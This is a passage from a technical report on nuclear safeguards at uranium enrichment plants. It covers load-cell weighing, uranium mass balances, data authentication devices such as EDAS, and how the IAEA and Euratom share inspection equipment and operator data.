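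Weights also limit how enriched the product can be. If the operator in the example enriched the uranium to 20 percent, 1,000 kilograms of feed would yield only about 23 kilograms of product. Adjusting the tails could not make up the shortfall, since 108 kilograms at 20 percent would contain 21.7 kilograms of uranium-235, three times as much as the feed brought in. A product cylinder that fills at the declared rate is therefore evidence against high enrichment, but not proof. The operator could feed in uranium that was already enriched or top up the cylinders with something else, so inspectors still need an enrichment monitor.

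### How small an imbalance can be seen

Garner and Whitaker expect an error of 9 kilograms each time the load cells weigh one of the large cylinders used for feed and tails, and 1.8 kilograms for a product cylinder. Their reference plant uses 780 feed cylinders, 720 product cylinders and 649 tails cylinders a year, and each needs one full weight and one empty weight. If the errors are random and independent, the uncertainty in the annual balance is

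√[2 × (780 + 649) × 9² + 2 × 720 × 1.8²] = 486 kilograms of UF6

This is 0.005 percent of the feed. The corresponding figure for uranium-235 is 2.27 kilograms, while a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium contains 75 kilograms. A single undeclared feed cylinder holding 11.9 tonnes would be unmistakable if its contents left through monitored stations.

These figures are probably too good for a real plant, because random errors largely cancel over thousands of weighings but shared errors do not. Boyer and colleagues list a systematic error of 0.05 percent among the performance targets for weighing. If every feed station had that error in the same direction, the measured annual feed would be wrong by 4.6 tonnes of UF6, containing 22 kilograms of uranium-235. Heating and cooling the cylinders can also take load cells to temperatures for which the manufacturers do not specify the error.

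Errors in the enrichment values are a larger problem. The 2.27 kilograms covers only errors in the weights and assumes that inspectors know each enrichment exactly. The reference plant's product contains about 31.5 tonnes of uranium-235 a year, so if the assumed enrichment were wrong by 1 percent throughout, the balance would be off by 315 kilograms, more than four significant quantities. The designers of the online enrichment monitor were aiming for 1 percent accuracy. Load cells are therefore much better at revealing undeclared feed, which disturbs the balance of total uranium, than at accounting for every kilogram of uranium-235.

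Load cells also fail. *The Uranium Cylinder Assay System for Enrichment Plant Safeguards* (Miller, Swinhoe and colleagues, 2010) cites a Urenco study that found reliability problems and questioned the cost of a system that inspectors could trust. Miller and colleagues designed a neutron counter for the Rokkasho plant in Japan that can estimate the uranium in a cylinder without weighing it, provided that the enrichment is known. The way UF6 settles inside the cylinder adds an uncertainty of about 5 percent, or some 73 kilograms of uranium in a typical product cylinder. The counter can therefore catch a grossly false weight, but it is far too imprecise to close a balance. ORNL's *Platform Scale Testing Center Fact Sheet* suggests that, with two load cells stacked at each corner of the scale, the operator and the IAEA could each monitor the same cylinder independently.

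### Trials at Portsmouth and with water

Some of the early evidence came from simulations without experimental confirmation. In *Safeguard Analysis of Material Flows in a Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant*, Cleary, Carchon and van der Meer (2009) modelled two diversions and found that continuous mass measurement could detect both.

In 2009, Oak Ridge tried load-cell monitoring at a working site, the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Ohio, where it monitored two process scales for six months while cylinders on them were filling (*Results of Continuous Load Cell Monitoring Field Trial for UF6 Withdrawals*, 2010). The main purpose was to test software that picks out the few readings that matter to an inspector, such as those showing that a cylinder has arrived or started filling. Krichinsky, Bates and colleagues (2009), in *A Mock UF6 Feed and Withdrawal System for Testing Safeguards Monitoring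 Systems*, explain how this kind of filter works. It first compares each reading with set thresholds and records an event whenever the weight changes significantly. It then compares the events with one another, using rules about how the process should run, and passes on only those that deserve attention.

Krichinsky and colleagues reported while the trial was still running that the data could already be used to identify operational events and process anomalies. This evidence is useful but fairly modest. The building was a transfer facility, where staff moved UF6 from one cylinder to another to combine leftovers or remove contaminants such as technetium-99. The process had no centrifuges and no separate product and tails, so the trial could not test the balances above. It covered two of the four transfer stations, and an operator hiding something could have used the other two. No one at Portsmouth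 tried to deceive the system, either.

Oak Ridge built a mock enrichment plant that uses water, where researchers can simulate leaks and diversions that the operator of a real plant would be unlikely to permit. It is roughly one-hundredth of the mass scale of a real plant and has three feed stations, three product stations and two tails stations. Pumps move water from the feed tanks into a large holding tank, which stands in for the cascades, and the water drains from there into the product and tails tanks. Researchers simulate a leak or a diversion with a thin side tube on the product line, fitted with the sort of drip controller that hospitals use for intravenous medicine.

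The station scales in the mock plant agreed with separate accountancy scales to within 0.15 percent of full scale for the large tanks and 0.1 percent for the small ones. Comparing the two sets of weights also helps check for falsified data, since an operator who falsified one set would have to falsify the other to match.

Snow, Garner and Whitaker (2013), in *Developing Load Cell Monitoring on the Mock UF6 Feed and Withdrawal System*, describe software that uses the weight at each station, and how fast it is changing, to classify the station as vacant, empty, filling or draining, or full. A tails station, for example, counts as filling if it holds up to 200 kilograms and is gaining between 0.009 and 0.075 kilograms a second. The states should follow a fixed order, from vacant to empty, filling, full and back to vacant. The software counts each completed cycle, adds up the mass transferred,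 and gives a warning when the order is wrong, as it would be if a half-filled cylinder suddenly disappeared.

Fixed rules like these may miss a small, slow diversion in which every station goes through its normal cycle. *Application of Condition-Based Monitoring Techniques for Remote Monitoring* reports proof-of-principle work on the mock plant using the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical method that accumulates evidence with each reading until it favours either normal or abnormal operation. Tests with water can show whether software detects missing mass, but the mock plant does not test the uranium-235 balance because its holding tank does not separate isotopes.

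### How quickly monitors could detect misuse

A year-end uranium balance would come too late for the scenario that Goldston and colleagues studied at Princeton. Their reference plant has eight units, each with ten cascades and a capacity of 500 tonnes of separative work a year. The operator secretly converts one unit to make weapons-grade uranium and leaves the other seven running on natural uranium.

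Load cells continuously weigh the cylinders that supply feed and collect product and tails. Inspectors use these weights to check whether the uranium entering the plant matches the uranium leaving it, after accounting for material still inside the equipment. A difference larger than the measurement error may indicate a faulty instrument, a missing record or diverted material. The balance can miss undeclared uranium if both its feed and its withdrawal bypass the load cells, so inspectors also use cameras, seals and environmental samples.

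If the plant started with ten days of stored 5 percent product and its other seven units kept producing more, it could make 17 significant quantities of highly enriched uranium a month, or 12 without the stored product. The study defines a significant quantity of this material as 26.9 kilograms of uranium at 94 percent enrichment. Neither figure includes the time needed to alter the pipes and install new stations, which the researchers thought might be a matter of days. They also warned that their scenarios gave only a qualitative sense of the problem.

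Goldston and colleagues argue that enrichment monitors, load cells and cylinder stations together would in principle detect this "quickly", because the normal flow through at least one unit would have to stop. They do not calculate a detection time, but they suggest that each instrument could send a two-bit message, perhaps every six hours, to report whether it was working and whether the plant seemed normal or needed a visit. At 17 significant quantities a month, the converted unit would make about a seventh of a significant quantity in six hours. If the first message after production began raised the alarm, the operator would not yet have enough for a weapon. With monthly inspections, the unit could make 17 significant quantities before an inspector arrived.

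The six-hour estimate depends on the IAEA treating a stopped flow as suspicious, but Goldston and colleagues point out that the operator could say the unit was down for maintenance. The load cells would then correctly record no flow, the enrichment monitors would have no flowing gas to measure, and the balance for the other units might still close. If maintenance were common, the IAEA could hardly send inspectors every time.

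The proposed remedies would monitor the unit itself while it was supposedly idle. Seals that report remotely could go on the sample ports an operator might use to re-pipe a cascade. Fitting new ports would release some UF6, which reacts with moisture in the air to form hydrogen fluoride, which lasers could detect. Cameras could report changes in the piping without releasing the images. An alert from any of these might justify an unannounced inspection, for which inspectors can enter the cascade halls on two hours' notice. But the false alarm rate would have to be extremely low, or the inspections would soon become a burden for everyone.

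### What a flow meter would add

Goldston and colleagues see the load cells as the weak point in this scheme because the IAEA does not fully control them. They recommend developing a UF6 flow meter for the header pipe, to sit next to the enrichment monitor under an IAEA seal. One design would put a restriction in the pipe and measure the pressure drop across it, which is simple but requires altering the pipe. Another would fire pulses of neutrons into the gas from outside the pipe and time the arrival of fission products downstream.

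Such a meter would give inspectors a second measurement of the flow, one that did not pass through the operator's controller. It could also expose a hidden cylinder feeding gas into the pipe upstream of the meter, because the measured flow would exceed the rate at which the monitored cylinders were losing weight. Multiplying the flow by the enrichment would give the rate at which uranium-235 was passing through the pipe.

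A basic flow meter that only met the specification Boyer and colleagues used in 2009 could not replace load cells in an annual balance. That specification allowed a random error of 10 to 20 percent and a systematic error of 2 to 6 percent. For feed, the systematic error was 4 percent, which would be 370 tonnes of UF6 over a year at Garner and Whitaker's plant. The meter would not be much faster than load cells either. If a feed cylinder loses 141 kilograms an hour, two weighings an hour apart, each with an independent error of 9 kilograms, give the flow to within about 10 percent.

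Boyer and colleagues also calculated how many samples inspectors need to send to a laboratory with different instruments. For a 50 percent chance of detecting a diversion at a plant with a capacity of 3,000 tonnes of separative work, the standard approach needs 109 samples a year. A system with the basic flow meter needs 153, because the extra samples have to make up for its poorer mass measurements. A better meter, with a random error of 4 percent, reduces the number to 38 when combined with a more accurate enrichment monitor. Using the operator's accountancy scales with that monitor reduces it to 15.

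The most accurate arrangement is thus the one that relies most on the operator's equipment. Boyer and colleagues wrote in 2010 that an unobtrusive flow meter had been an elusive goal for years, and the ultrasonic devices described earlier had not measured flowing UF6 when their developers reported in 2019. Even a coarse meter would help inspectors check whether the load-cell data are plausible.

### Process secrets and the sampling rate

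Operators object that frequent readings would reveal too much about how their plants run. Goldston and colleagues attribute this objection to commercial interests and the risk of spreading sensitive technology. It is hard to dismiss, because some of the same detail would help inspectors. *The real time mass evaluation system* describes simulations in which undeclared operation of a cascade causes brief disturbances in the mass balance. Readings frequent enough to capture those disturbances would probably also reveal how the cascades normally run.

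One reply is to limit how often the IAEA receives a weight. Garner and Whitaker tested how infrequent the readings could be by simulating up to 50,000 cylinder cycles with random variations in the time each step takes. They assumed that inspectors would take the first reading above zero as a cylinder's starting weight and the last as its final weight. If readings are infrequent, a cylinder may have been draining or filling for hours before the first one, which would make the inspectors' figure for the uranium transferred too small. The table gives the resulting errors for the reference plant in kilograms of uranium-235 a year.

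| Time between readings | Feed | Product | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1,622 | 1,373 | 569 |
| 12 hours | 319 | 169 | 74 |
| 6 hours | 170 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 hours | 83 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 hours | 38 | 0.7 | 0.01 |
| 2 hours | 8 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 hour | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Garner and Whitaker add the errors for daily readings and get an apparent discrepancy of 3,563 kilograms, more than 47 significant quantities, at a plant where nothing is wrong. That total may be too high. Infrequent readings should understate both what enters the plant and what leaves it, so the errors should partly cancel. But with readings every four hours, the feed error alone exceeds a significant quantity, which supports their recommendation of readings at least every three hours. They suggest that readings might be necessary every two hours for feed stations, and that every six hours might be sufficient for product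 and tails.

If a connected hose adds 7 kilograms to a cylinder's measured weight, and inspectors receive one reading with the hose attached and the other without it, they will get the wrong mass for that cylinder. Even with hourly readings, the resulting annual errors are 77 kilograms of uranium-235 each for feed and product. The proposed solution is an extra reading whenever someone opens or closes the station door. This would improve the weights at the two moments that matter for the balance without revealing any more about the days in between.

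A second reply is to record data often but send them off-site rarely, or only in summary. Boyer and colleagues discuss a daily signal of green, yellow, orange or red, with the underlying data following later. Such a signal would protect the plant's secrets, but inspectors at headquarters would have no data to confirm that the instruments had done their checks.

Infrequent transmission also makes a breakdown more serious, because the IAEA may not discover it until the next data are due. Boyer and colleagues calculated that a week-long total failure at a plant with a capacity of 9,000 tonnes of separative work would leave 96 cylinders unmonitored, including more than 16 significant quantities of product. With monthly transmission, the number rises to 412. If the operator had to keep its cylinders on site until the IAEA confirmed the data, inspectors could still measure the full product and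 tails cylinders afterwards. Feed measurements would be harder to recover because those cylinders would be empty by then. Boyer and colleagues judged that losing a month of data in a year would be tolerable at a small plant, but no more than a week would be at a large one.

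## Authenticating instruments and data

A uranium balance depends on weights, which at a typical enrichment plant pass through the operator's controller before the IAEA receives them. If someone changed them on the way, the balance would be unreliable. Inspectors therefore need some assurance about both the instruments and the data. How much they need depends on who might try to interfere.

### The assumed adversary

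The IAEA designs its equipment to withstand attack by a state. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, call this adversary the "National Level Threat". (Tolk was at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that develops safeguards equipment, and Zendel was at the IAEA.) The adversary knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret cryptographic keys. It can probably get a copy of the instrument to practise on. It has a nation's computing power, and its experts may know of unpublished flaws in the operating system. If it damages an enclosure, it can make an exact replacement. It has free access to every cable outside the sealed enclosures, and it can put shielding or a radioactive source near a detector.

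This caution makes sense even at a plant run by a respectable company, because the IAEA is checking on the company's state, which could call on all these resources and might order the company to help. Tolk and Zendel also point out that people often ask whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with the IAEA's data or equipment, and that without adequate protection the only valid answer is "I don't know".

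Keeping the design secret is no defence against an adversary this well informed. Protection has to come from keys the adversary doesn't have, which mainly protect the data, and from barriers it can't cross without leaving a trace, which mainly protect the equipment. The IAEA treats protecting data and protecting equipment as separate problems, since someone can change data after it leaves an unaltered instrument, or alter the instrument and never touch the data it sends.

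### Protecting the instrument

Equipment authentication is assurance that an instrument is the approved one, works as designed and has not been altered. It relies heavily on tamper-indicating enclosures, which are housings that show visible or electronic signs if someone has opened or penetrated them. Tolk and Zendel want these enclosures around the sensors and data cables as well as the electronics, and want them sealed whenever an adversary could reach the instrument.

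A seal shows whether someone has opened an enclosure's lid, but not whether someone has cut a hole in the back and patched it. Inspectors therefore have to examine the whole surface, which is why Tolk and Zendel recommend designs with as little surface as possible. If an adversary can make exact copies, inspectors also have to establish that an undamaged enclosure is the one the IAEA installed. Equipment that monitors itself for tampering helps because it doesn't rely on what an inspector can see months later.

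Authentication causes problems for an operator who wants to use the same instrument as the inspectors. Tolk and Merkle point out that it severely limits the operator's access, which can make the equipment difficult to repair and maintain. Any arrangement for joint use has to address repair and maintenance.

Before the IAEA deploys an instrument, it also requires a vulnerability assessment, in which specialists look for ways to defeat the design. According to *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (2010), passing is only one of many requirements, but a bad result can delay the project, add considerable expense or end it. Where the IAEA shares equipment with another party, Tolk and Zendel call for a second analysis of the system as the parties will actually use it. A sensor that is safe from tampering in a locked IAEA cabinet may not be safe once its cable runs through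 someone else's control room. They also warn that adding authentication to a finished design has proved expensive and may be impossible.

### Protecting the data

Data authentication is a cryptographic process. Tolk and Zendel define it as assurance that the designated sensor collected the data in the appropriate time window and that nobody has modified them since.

The usual tool for authenticating data is a digital signature. The instrument holds a private key, which is a very large secret number, and combines it with each message to calculate the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to check a signature but not to produce one. If the instrument signs a weight of 2,214 kilograms and someone changes it to 2,204, the check fails. This works even if the adversary knows all the mathematics, as long as the private key stays secret.

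A simpler method uses one shared key to create and check authentication codes, but then anyone who can check a message can also forge one. In *Verifiable Process Monitoring Through Enhanced Data Authentication*, Ross, Baldwin and colleagues prefer public keys where an operator and an inspectorate both rely on the data. The operator can then verify the data independently, and neither side can invent a measurement that the other would accept as genuine. In a dispute, this would protect an honest operator as well as the inspectorate.

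A signature alone doesn't show when a measurement was taken. Without a timestamp, someone could present a genuine reading from last month as today's. The instrument therefore has to add the time before it signs, so inspectors also have to trust its clock.

The private key needs at least as much protection as the sensor. One method is to store the key in a chip that erases it when someone opens the housing. The inspectorate also has to know that a public key belongs to the instrument it approved and not to a copy. Naumann, Schwier and colleagues describe enrolment tools that generate private keys and use the IAEA's internal certification authority to certify the matching public keys. They considered the signatures impractical to defeat after an upgrade in 2014, "provided that the correct procedures are followed". That condition is important because an adversary that lacks only the keys has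 a strong incentive to try to obtain them.

Where the data are signed also matters. Suppose a load cell sends its signal along a cable to a weighing indicator, which passes the weight to a computer for signing. Someone who alters the weight before it reaches the computer will get a valid signature on the altered weight. Tolk and Zendel therefore require data to be authenticated before an adversary can modify them. Ross and colleagues would ideally sign on the chip that acquires the measurement. They could not do this in the short term, so they settled for signing close to the instrument's communications port, with a short cable in a conduit that reveals tampering.

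Only a physical barrier can protect data between the sensor and the point where it is signed, because a signature cannot protect data that has not yet been signed. For this reason, *Containment and Surveillance* (2008) argues that authentication implies tamper-indicating functions.

### Finding missing messages

An operator could delete an unwanted reading, and the signatures on the other readings would still be valid. A message counter makes such a deletion visible. The instrument numbers each message and signs the number along with the reading. If the inspectorate receives messages 101, 102 and 105, it knows that 103 and 104 are missing, and renumbering 105 to hide the gap would invalidate its signature.

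*Louisiana Enrichment Services Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant Authentication Issues* (Damico, 2011) describes a system with counters of this kind at the K-Area Material Storage facility, a US plutonium store in South Carolina. Messages from the IAEA's seals pass through the operator's computers and are stored in the same database as the operator's own data. The operator's software then extracts them for the IAEA. Because authentication starts at the seals, the IAEA can notice a missing message without trusting any of the computers in between.

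The system also counts events. A counter on a seal, for example, might record how many times someone had opened it. If the counter went from 7 to 9 but only one report arrived, the inspectorate would know there had been another opening.

A message counter reveals a gap only when a later message arrives. If everything stops after message 105, the counter cannot show whether there was ever a message 106. Many instruments therefore send regular "heartbeat" messages, so that silence is suspicious. A gap also does not show what the missing messages contained or why they are missing, since a deletion can look just like a fault.

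The filters that operators want further complicate authentication. Under the draft safeguards approach that Damico discusses, a filter would pass on only the agreed types of data at the agreed intervals. The operator would probably develop the filter, because it would run on the operator's network, and the IAEA would have to trust it to deliver all the agreed data.

Signatures and counters would not automatically solve this. If the filter averaged or reformatted the readings, the original signatures would no longer match, and if it passed on only a selection, many counter numbers would be missing for legitimate reasons. The sensor could produce a separate numbered series for the IAEA at the agreed interval. But Damico expected that the operator's existing systems would probably not work with authentication data, and that the data might need their own transmission path.

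### Three designs for sharing a scale

Damico's presentation compares three ways for the operator and the IAEA to share a scale at a single plant, Urenco's in Eunice, New Mexico. In all three, the cylinder rests on a platform supported by transducers (load cells or similar sensors).

With **shared electronics**, the operator's weighing indicator converts the signal into a weight and sends it to both the operator and the IAEA. Nobody has to modify the scale, so this is the easiest design to install. But the IAEA has to trust electronics that are complex and often proprietary.

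With a **split signal**, the IAEA copies the load cell's signal before it reaches the operator's indicator and converts the copy with its own protected electronics. This is more intrusive and looks much more independent, but the operator's electronics can still influence the signal that both parties receive, because a load cell's signal is proportional to its supply voltage. Damico warns that the IAEA's separate electronics can give a "false sense of security".

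With separate transducers, the IAEA has its own sensor on the scale and its own electronics and cables in tamper-indicating enclosures. This requires retrofitting the scale or modifying a standard model. A vulnerability review found this to be the best of the three designs.

A little algebra shows why it matters where the two paths separate. Let M be the true weight, d an error that someone introduces before the signal splits, and e₁ and e₂ the ordinary measurement errors of the two sets of electronics. The operator's figure is M + d + e₁ and the IAEA's is M + d + e₂. The difference between them is

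(M + d + e₁) − (M + d + e₂) = e₁ − e₂

so the false part of the reading has cancelled out. Suppose that d is 50 kilograms and the ordinary errors are each about 1.8 kilograms, the figure that Garner and Whitaker expect for a product cylinder. If those errors are independent, the two outputs will typically agree to within about 2.5 kilograms, although both are wrong by 50.

With separate transducers, an error in the operator's sensor affects only the operator's figure. The difference is then d + e₁ − e₂, and 50 kilograms is about 20 times the normal scatter. The table extends this reasoning to other places where a false weight could arise, and shows whether comparing the operator's figure with the IAEA's would reveal it, assuming that the IAEA's own equipment is intact.

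| Source of the false weight | Shared electronics | Split signal | Separate transducers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extra force on the platform | No | No | No |
| The operator's transducer | No | No | Yes |
| The operator's scale electronics | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| The operator's records, after the IAEA's copy leaves | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table entry is "sometimes" because the result depends on whether the electronics disturb the signal itself or only miscalculate the operator's weight. Even the best design fails in the first row, because a force on the platform acts on every transducer underneath it. Damico calls this the "thumb on the scale". Enclosing the scale to prevent this is hard because its mechanical parts must move freely. Draughts, fans and air rising from a warm cylinder can also bias a weight even when nobody is cheating.

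### Copying an operator's signal

An inspectorate that can't install its own sensor can at least protect its copy of the operator's signal. This is called branching. Sandia developed a device for it, the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS), with Euratom and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They demonstrated an early version in April 2010 with a scale, a pressure sensor and a laser rangefinder.

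Inspectors and operators want different things from such a device. Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Enhanced Data Authentication System* (EDAS), write that inspectors need the copy of the signal to be accurate to the bit, complete, authentic, meaningful and confidential. Above all, the operator requires that EDAS never interfere with the original signal, even if the device fails or an inspector misuses it. The operator must also be able to bypass it physically at any time and for any reason.

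The prototype is a box of 9.5 by 6 by 4 centimetres that fits into the cable between the sensor and the operator's equipment. Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation*, explain how it handles the signal:

1. The operator's line runs through the box without a break, so it works even when the box has no power.
2. A tap on the line leads through a resistor, which limits the current, to a receiver that converts the signal into a form the box can process.
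3. The copied data cross an isolation barrier, which separates the two sides electrically and lets data pass only towards the inspector.
4. A small processor gathers the data into packets, adds a timestamp, signs each packet and encrypts it.
5. The inspector's computer receives the packets, decrypts them and checks the signatures.

The box also sends signed heartbeat messages. It uses elliptic-curve signatures with 283-bit parameters and a 128-bit encryption key. Unlike signing, encryption keeps outsiders from reading the data, but an eavesdropper can still tell whether the box is running. Tolk and Zendel consider this kind of information useful to an adversary, who might exploit a failure.

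EDAS copies data without interpreting them, so inspectors need some other way to know what the data mean. Thomas and colleagues give the deliberately exaggerated example of an operator who reads "on" as "off" and "off" as "on", in which case a perfect copy of the messages would mislead the inspector.

The promise not to interfere also limits how accurate the copy can be. *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, reports that the box could in theory misread a bit because its clock and the sending device's clock drift apart. The hardware manufacturer put the probability at much less than 1 percent even in the most demanding case, and months of testing never produced the error. Ethernet and USB connections can correct damaged data, but EDAS could not take part in the correction because it is only allowed to listen. The operator would receive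 the corrected data, while the inspector might be left with the error.

### The trial at Springfields

Euratom and Sandia tried EDAS at Westinghouse's Springfields fuel factory in England, at a portal where UF6 cylinders enter and leave. One box copied data from a barcode scanner and another from a scale. The trial ran from March to November 2015 (Thomas 2016, *Function and Purpose of EDAS in a Safeguards Context*).

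Thomas, Hymel and colleagues report in *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* that the boxes copied 698 barcode events and 663 weighing events over these nine months, all of which matched the operator's records. Euratom considered the trial a full success, and the operator was satisfied that EDAS had not interfered with the plant.

The absence of errors in 1,361 events is strong evidence that EDAS copied the data accurately. The true error rate is probably below about 0.2 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence, if errors are random and independent). The result is much weaker evidence that the weights were right, because the operator's records and the EDAS copy came from the same scale. A false reading would have appeared in both, as in Damico's shared-electronics design.

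The box was also connected after the operator's weighing terminal, at a point the operator had agreed to. The scale sent readings to the terminal continuously, but EDAS received one only when the plant's system requested it. The inspectorate therefore had a faithful copy of the weighings the operator chose to record, but not a complete record of what was on the scale.

Even when copied perfectly, a single weight did not show whether the cylinder was arriving or leaving, whether it was full or empty, or whether staff were weighing the same cylinder twice. Because barcodes recur over time, however, inspectors can subtract one weight from another, estimate how long each cylinder stays, and work out roughly how much UF6 the plant processes. Thomas and colleagues found that they could correlate the barcode and weighing data to build a fuller picture of activity at the site. There were 35 more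 barcode events than weighing events, possibly because staff scanned some cylinders more than once. But perfect copying within each set of data does not show whether every scanned cylinder was also weighed.

The trial also exposed faults, which Hymel and Thomas (2016) list in *EDAS Technology and Commercialization*:

- The box did not keep accurate time, because its clock reset whenever it lost power.
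- It could not detect a disconnected signal cable, or data travelling on wires in the cable that it did not monitor.
- It needed a tamper-indicating enclosure to protect its cryptographic keys.
- Its cryptographic scheme had room for improvement.

The clock fault would let the box put a genuine signature on the wrong time. The cable fault is more serious because operators insist on being able to bypass the box. Someone could disconnect it and join the operator's two cables, and the heartbeats would continue as normal. To the inspectorate, this would look like a day with little activity at the portal. Without a proper enclosure, an adversary who could get at the private key could sign their own data and might not need to disturb the cable.

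Hymel and Thomas describe a new version intended to fix these problems. It has a battery-backed clock accurate to five parts per million, or about two and a half minutes a year. It detects disconnected cables and activity on unused wires, and a circuit destroys the private key within about 50 microseconds of detecting tampering. The parts would cost about $370 per box in a batch of ten. This version was still being tested in December 2016.

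There is no clear public evidence that Euratom or the IAEA adopted EDAS after the trial, but inspectorates don't publish everything they install. In 2016 Sandia National Laboratories was negotiating with commercial vendors, one of which was evaluating the system under a test licence. The IAEA was also interested, and in its research plan for 2012 to 2023 it gave high urgency to finding secure ways of using operators' instruments. Sandia filed a patent application in November 2017, which led to the patent *Non-intrusive data authentication systems and methods* (Thomas, Hymel and Baldwin, 2020). The developers meant EDAS to complement independent instruments, not to replace them.

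### A valid signature on a false reading

Suppose the IAEA has followed all of this advice. Its own transducer sits under the scale in an intact enclosure, the private key is safe, the clock is right and no message is missing. If something then presses on the platform with a force equivalent to 50 kilograms, the transducer measures the total force correctly, the instrument signs the result, and the IAEA receives an authentic record of a weight that is 50 kilograms too high. No cryptographic check can detect the error, because nobody has changed the data.

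If someone puts shielding between the pipe and an enrichment monitor's detector, the detector will correctly count the gamma rays that reach it, but the calculated enrichment will be too low. Tolk and Zendel's adversary can do this without breaking a code or opening an enclosure.

Even when a full cylinder is weighed correctly, the calculated amount of uranium can be wrong if the recorded weight of the empty cylinder, known as the tare, is wrong. Damico notes that the tare is difficult to measure accurately once a cylinder has been in use, and that adding or removing weights can easily change it. If the recorded tare is 20 kilograms too low, the calculated mass of UF6 will be 20 kilograms too high, even if the scale is accurate and the signature is valid.

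An operator's unsigned logbook may be accurate, but the inspectorate cannot tell from the logbook alone.

To catch a reading that is authentic but false, inspectors need another measurement that the same disturbance would not affect. For a cylinder, this could be its weight on a different scale, a neutron count of its contents or the uranium balance for the whole plant. Cameras might show what was touching the scale's platform, and reference weights could reveal a lasting bias in the scale.

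Authentication makes comparisons between instruments more useful because it narrows down the possible sources of a discrepancy. If two signed weights for the same cylinder differ by 50 kilograms, inspectors can largely rule out the operator's network and database and concentrate on the two scales and what happened to the cylinder between weighings. With unsigned weights, any computer that had handled the data could also be the cause.

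## Joint use of equipment and operator data

Giving the IAEA its own load cells, electronics and enclosures makes a false weight easier to catch, but it also means buying, calibrating and repairing two sets of equipment for the same cylinder. Joint use avoids some of this expense by having inspectorates, state authorities or an operator share equipment under agreed rules. The term covers several arrangements, which differ in who could falsify a measurement.

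| Arrangement | Who controls the instrument | Who sees the readings |
|---|---|---|
| Two inspectorates share an instrument | The inspectorates | Both inspectorates |
| An inspectorate and an operator share an instrument | The inspectorate, which keeps it under seal | The inspectorate, and the operator on agreed terms |
| An inspectorate receives an operator's data | The operator | The operator, and the inspectorate through a copy |

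When two inspectorates share an instrument, the main danger is a mistake that misleads both, because neither is inspecting the other. An operator that shares an instrument with its inspector learns how well the inspector's equipment performs. If the operator supplies data from its own equipment, it can also change the measurement.

### How the IAEA and Euratom share the work

The IAEA and Euratom both inspect enrichment plants in the European Union, so their inspectors could easily duplicate each other's measurements. Tolk and Zendel cite two paragraphs of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's 1971 model for safeguards agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons, as the legal basis for joint use. These paragraphs require the IAEA to "make full use of the State's system of accounting" for nuclear material and avoid unnecessary duplication. This gives the IAEA a reason to share equipment, but doesn't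 oblige it to accept any particular instrument or reading.

INFCIRC/193, the agreement between the IAEA, Euratom and the EU's non-nuclear-weapon states, came into force in 1977. It repeats the duty to avoid duplication and requires the IAEA to take account of how effective Euratom's safeguards are. But it also requires the IAEA's verification to include "independent measurements and observations". The IAEA therefore has to make some measurements of its own without repeating all of Euratom's.

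In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026), Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, describes how the IAEA and Euratom tried to resolve this. At some plants, the IAEA originally sent as many inspectors as Euratom to watch Euratom's inspectors work. At enrichment plants, which needed more inspection, the two organisations formed joint teams. These teams systematically duplicated routine inspections, although the agreement was supposed to prevent such duplication.

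In April 1992 the organisations agreed on a New Partnership Approach. Its main principle is "one-job-one-person": one inspector carries out a task for both organisations, with quality checks so that each can reach its own conclusion. The organisations also share laboratory capacity, cooperate on training and use common instruments to replace some visits. Each keeps the right to decide what it needs to verify.

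Euratom can act directly against an operator, while the IAEA's powers come from agreements with states. Euratom's inspectors may at all times have access to the places, data and people they need. If someone opposes an inspection, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice to order it, and the president must decide within three days. Penalties for operators range from a warning to the withdrawal of their nuclear material. No court can settle a dispute about an IAEA agreement, and nobody has yet used the arbitration panels that the agreements provide for.

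The IAEA can search more widely for undeclared material under an additional protocol that took effect in 2004. In one EU country, its inspectors used the protocol to find material that the operator's accounts had listed as used up, discarded or transferred to waste. The IAEA took no enforcement measures, but it passed on the information, and the European Commission issued a warning in 2021.

This cooperation makes surprise inspections harder to organise. Euratom must join some random inspections at only 24 to 48 hours' notice from the IAEA, so it keeps inspectors on standby. Mildenstein also argues that applying the one-person principle fully without Euratom's involvement would be legally complex. She may well be right, but the argument also protects her employer's role.

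France has nuclear weapons, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require it to accept IAEA safeguards. Under France's voluntary offer agreement, the IAEA can choose to inspect particular civil facilities. Euratom safeguards apply to all nuclear material in France that is not set aside for defence.

### What operators owe Euratom

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) sets out what operators must record, report and make available. It took effect in July 2025 and replaced a regulation from 2005. An evaluation had found that the old rules were becoming less effective, mostly because of changes in technology and the nuclear sector, as the European Commission (2025) explained when it announced the change. Several provisions affect how easily inspectors can use an operator's data:

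- **Design information.** The operator of a new plant must send the Commission a preliminary declaration as soon as it has defined the main design options. A complete declaration is due at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives.
- **Rules for each plant.** After consulting the operator and the state, the Commission decides where the operator must measure material and how it must keep records. Surveillance measures follow arrangements agreed with the operator.
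- **Operating records.** Inspectors can see the original records, including calibration data, in electronic form if they exist in that form. They can also request copies, but must give reasons.
- **Transfer to the IAEA.** The Commission may pass on any information it obtains under the regulation.

The regulation's articles do not mention joint-use equipment. A duty to show inspectors the weighing records is weaker than a duty to send them every weight as it is measured, because an operator has more time to alter records before inspectors request them. Continuous data sharing therefore seems to depend on an agreement for each plant. The provisions on early design information should make such agreements easier to reach, since making room for inspectors' cables and cabinets is much cheaper at the drawing stage than in a finished building.

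### Common data systems

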